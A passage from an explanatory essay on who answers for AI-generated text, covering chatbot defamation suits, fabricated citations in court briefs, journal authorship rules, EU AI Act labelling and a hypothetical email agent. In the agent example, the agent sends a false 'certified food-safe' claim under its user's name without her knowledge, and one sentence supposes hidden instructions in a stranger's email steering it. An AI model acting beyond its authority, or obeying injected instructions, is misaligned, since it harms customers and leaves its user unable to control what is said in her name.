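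The activist Robby Starbuck has got further with his Delaware suit against Google, whose chatbots allegedly accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. Judge Meghan Adams allowed the case to proceed on July 24, 2026, according to Claims Journal (2026). As a public figure, Starbuck must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the claims were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. That is difficult when no employee had read the sentences before they appeared. Starbuck therefore argues that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to dismiss it before seeing the evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) treats it as a case of a chatbot allegedly informing on its maker. If Sparrow and Flenady are right, the chatbot's output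 is not testimony, and Starbuck will need engineers or documents to support his theory.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the strongest case on damage. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that former customers said they canceled their contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. There had been no such lawsuit. Unlike Riehl, these customers believed what they read and acted on it. The company seeks more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026.

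| Case | False claim | Result so far | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, British Columbia | Travelers can claim a discount afterward | Airline had to pay | Decided February 2024 |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A radio host embezzled money | OpenAI won | Decided May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta, Delaware | An activist took part in the Capitol riot | Settled after four months | Closed in 2025 |
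| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | The activist committed sexual assault | Judge refused to dismiss | Continuing since July 2026 |
| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | A company deceived its customers | No ruling on liability | In state court since January 2026 |
| MacIsaac v. Google, Ontario | A fiddler was a sex offender | No ruling on liability | Continuing in June 2026 |
| Association v. Grok's operator, Hamburg | The association got government money | Operator liable | Decided September 2025 |
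| Consumer association v. clinic, Hamm | Two doctors were specialists | Clinic liable | Not final; further appeal allowed |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | A publisher ran scams | Google liable | Google plans to appeal |

The two countries differ partly because the plaintiffs wanted different things. The Munich publisher asked Google to stop, and under German law did not have to prove that Google was at fault. Walters asked for money and had to prove both fault and damage. An American statute, Section 230, also protects internet platforms from liability for what other people post. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that this protection should not cover accusations that a company's own program made up. The victim of an ordinary post can at least in theory sue whoever wrote it, but here there may be no other author. The Munich judges gave much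 the same reason.

Defendants in these cases have relied on two excuses. One is that the machine acted on its own, which failed in British Columbia and in Hamm. The other is that nobody should have believed the machine, which failed in Germany but helped OpenAI in Georgia. The second excuse is the greater threat to answerability, because a company could use it to publish anything it liked under a standing warning. Tedone suggests that this excuse may become harder to sustain as people rely more on AI. A company that advertises its answers as dependable will have trouble persuading a judge that nobody should have believed them.

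### Lawyers and scientists who sign

Lawyers were among the first professionals to test whether they could blame a chatbot for their errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a New York lawyer named Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking it. It cited six court decisions that did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges named on the invented opinions. He punished them for presenting the cases as real and standing by them after the other side questioned them. He saw nothing wrong with using AI to help with a brief.

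Courts have since applied the rule to lawyers who were further from the software. In an English case of 2025, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that a lawyer cannot hand over the duty to check to a client, and it referred the solicitor to his regulator. In a California appeal the same year, 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the opening brief were invented. The judges fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because they had not noticed the inventions either.

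Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with material invented by AI. It listed 509 cases in early November 2025 and more than 1,200 by April 2026, an increase of nearly five a day. Many involve people without lawyers, and the database leaves out fabrications that nobody caught. Lawyers and litigants often break the rule, and judges keep enforcing it. Violations and enforcement have both risen, as one would expect if compliance had fallen while the norm stayed the same. But fines of a few thousand dollars evidently do not deter everyone, and some judges have begun removing lawyers from cases.

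Scientific journals quickly settled who answers for machine text. After a few papers listed ChatGPT as an author in late 2022 and early 2023, the publishers of *Nature* and *Science* both banned the practice. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, and an international committee of medical editors soon adopted similar rules. Their main reason was that a program cannot take responsibility for the work, as an author must. Human authors therefore answer for every part of a paper, including anything a model produced. The rules did not address whether a program could write something original.

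The journals also ask authors to disclose substantial use of AI, but authors mostly ignore this, as Saad and Ting found in astronomy. Even when a paper leaves the disclosure out, it is still clear that the people who signed it are to blame for a false result.

### Labels and signatures

Journals have good reason to treat disclosing how a text was made and taking responsibility for it as separate duties, since a text can carry a label without a signature, or the reverse. An automated weather bulletin can have both a label and the name of the agency responsible for it. A newspaper column drafted by a model can have its author's signature but no label. A website of unsigned articles marked "AI-generated" has only a label, so a reader misled by its advice knows what kind of system produced it but has nobody to complain to.

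The European Union's AI Act deals mostly with labels. Under Article 50, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that other software can detect, though EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until December 2 to comply. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

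The duty to disclose that published text is machine-written does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor checks an AI draft and takes responsibility for it need not tell readers that a model wrote it. This exception suits readers who want someone to blame for errors, but not those who want to know whether a person thought about the subject.

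A label also does little for someone whom a false statement has harmed. The Munich judges found that the AI Act gave the publisher no new right except to complain to a regulator, so they had to rely on much older rules about personal and business reputation. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties on published text, so it does not require a man to disclose that a chatbot wrote his angry post about a restaurant.

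Some organizations label human writing instead. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Writers may put it on a book if a person wrote the text, even if they used AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling. The guild lists the books in a public register and can take action against misuse of the mark. But the guild relies on the author's statement, since no detector could reliably prove that a book is human. The mark is therefore itself testimony, and readers can trust it only as far as they think shame or fear would keep writers from lying.

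Officials can also keep signing decisions when they could not defend the reasons given in them, which *Unowned Reasons*, a thesis on AI in government, calls "answerability theater." Suppose an official must sign 120 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day. He has four minutes for each, enough to notice a wrong name but not to reconstruct why the model rejected a claim for disability support. A claimant who appeals can blame the official but still may not get an explanation. The thesis argues that this would be a fault even if every decision were correct, because someone must be able to defend, revise or withdraw the reasons for each one. It proposes excluding AI-generated reasons from binding decisions when nobody can do this.

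### An email the sender never saw

Personal agents, which act on a user's behalf without asking about each step, combine most of these problems. Suppose Elena makes furniture and has an agent that reads and answers her email. A café owner asks whether the varnish on her tables is safe for food. The agent replies, "Yes, it is certified food-safe," above Elena's name. The varnish has no such certificate. The café owner buys twelve tables, a health inspector objects, and the owner spends $1,800 to have them refinished. Elena learns of the message only after this happens.

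On a commitment account, Elena asserted that the varnish was certified. She authorized the agent to answer customers in her name, so the message was a proxy assertion, and the café owner may hold her to it. She did not lie, because she had no belief about what the message said. The commitment account describes the situation better than one that requires the speaker to have a belief. On that account, nobody asserted anything, even though the café owner got a clear answer to a factual question and paid for twelve tables because of it.

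Elena is probably liable as well, although the details depend on where she lives. American law generally treats a program as a tool of the person who uses it. Nearly every state has adopted a model statute under which a program can form a contract for its user even if the user never reviewed the terms. A seller's factual statement about goods can also count as a warranty whether or not she meant to give one, so the café owner could claim his $1,800 without proving that Elena was careless. She might try to recover the money from the company that makes the agent, but its terms of service probably limit what it owes her.

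The answer is less clear if Elena had told the agent only to arrange meetings. The agent would then have exceeded its authority, but the café owner could not have known that. The law often protects someone who reasonably relied on an appearance of authority that another person created, and Elena created one by giving the agent her email account. If a stranger had instead sent her an email with hidden instructions that caused the agent to write to the café, the agent's message would be closer to a forged letter. Elena might still be at fault for using an agent that strangers could control so easily, but there is little settled law on this.

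The rule matters because it determines who takes care. Suppose Elena's agent makes 50 factual claims about her products each month, and one in a hundred is false and costs a customer $200 on average. The expected harm is $100 a month. Reading these messages before they go out would take Elena a minute each, or about $25 of her time a month. She will read them if she has to pay for the harm. Otherwise, she can say "my agent wrote it" and save $25 while her customers lose $100. Schneier and Sanders make the same point about companies, which would have a strong reason to replace their staff with AI if doing so also freed them from blame for mistakes. They want the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

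The café owner is entitled to expect Elena to correct the mistake, bear the cost and not blame the software, but not to infer from the message that she checked the varnish or even thought about his question. He still knows from her name who will answer for the claim, but the name is no longer evidence of what she believes. If her belief matters to him, as it might well when his customers' health is at stake, he should ask her to confirm the claim herself. A note that an AI assistant wrote the message would let him know when to ask. If the note instead told him not to rely on the message, Elena would be trying to avoid responsibility for the claim while still using it to make the sale.

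If the agent instead falsely tells a friend that Elena missed dinner because she was ill, the friend can still expect an apology from Elena, but no court will order one. The surveys have not yet covered whether people would accept "my agent made that up" as an excuse from a friend.

### Texts that escape

Institutions have so far mostly held people and firms responsible for the machine text they use, when those people and firms can be found. This has been true of airlines, clinics, lawyers and scientists, and in Germany of a search engine. American defamation law is the main exception, and its most important cases are still open. The sample is biased, however, because people rarely sue senders they cannot find, so court records seldom include them.

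Anonymous posts are the clearest gap in accountability. A person who uses a model to write false reviews is as liable as if he had typed them, but the victim must first find out who he is. That may require a court order for the platform's records, which is rarely worth seeking over one review and is of little help if he lives abroad. In the United States, Section 230 usually protects the platform from liability for the review.

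Models that anyone can download widen the gap. When a company runs a model on its own servers, a court can order it to change the output, as the Munich court did. Once people have copied a model to their own computers, its developer can no longer filter what it writes or see who is using it, and users may be able to remove any built-in marking. Accountability then depends on whether someone can identify the user. If the clinic in Hamm had run a downloaded model on its website, the court's reasoning would still have applied, because it depended on the clinic's control over its own chatbot.

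Private advice poses a different problem because its harm is hard to see, even though the company behind the chatbot is easy to find. If a chatbot makes a false accusation to a single user, the person accused may never hear of it. The law firm Benesch notes that it is unclear whether the platform, the user who asked for it or no one "published" such an answer. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which about 10 percent of Google's overviews contained mistakes, and calculate that this would mean 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That assumes every search produces an overview, so the real figure is lower. But even a hundredth of that figure would be 160 a second, and courts have ruled on only a handful of faulty summaries.

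A user who gets bad advice has not been defamed, so he needs another legal basis for a claim. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If he wins, companies will have a reason to take responsibility for advice on which someone's life may depend. A lawsuit will still make no sense for a user who got the wrong cooking time or a bad argument to use against his brother. Nobody answers for most of this minor advice, which may be the machine text that people read most often.
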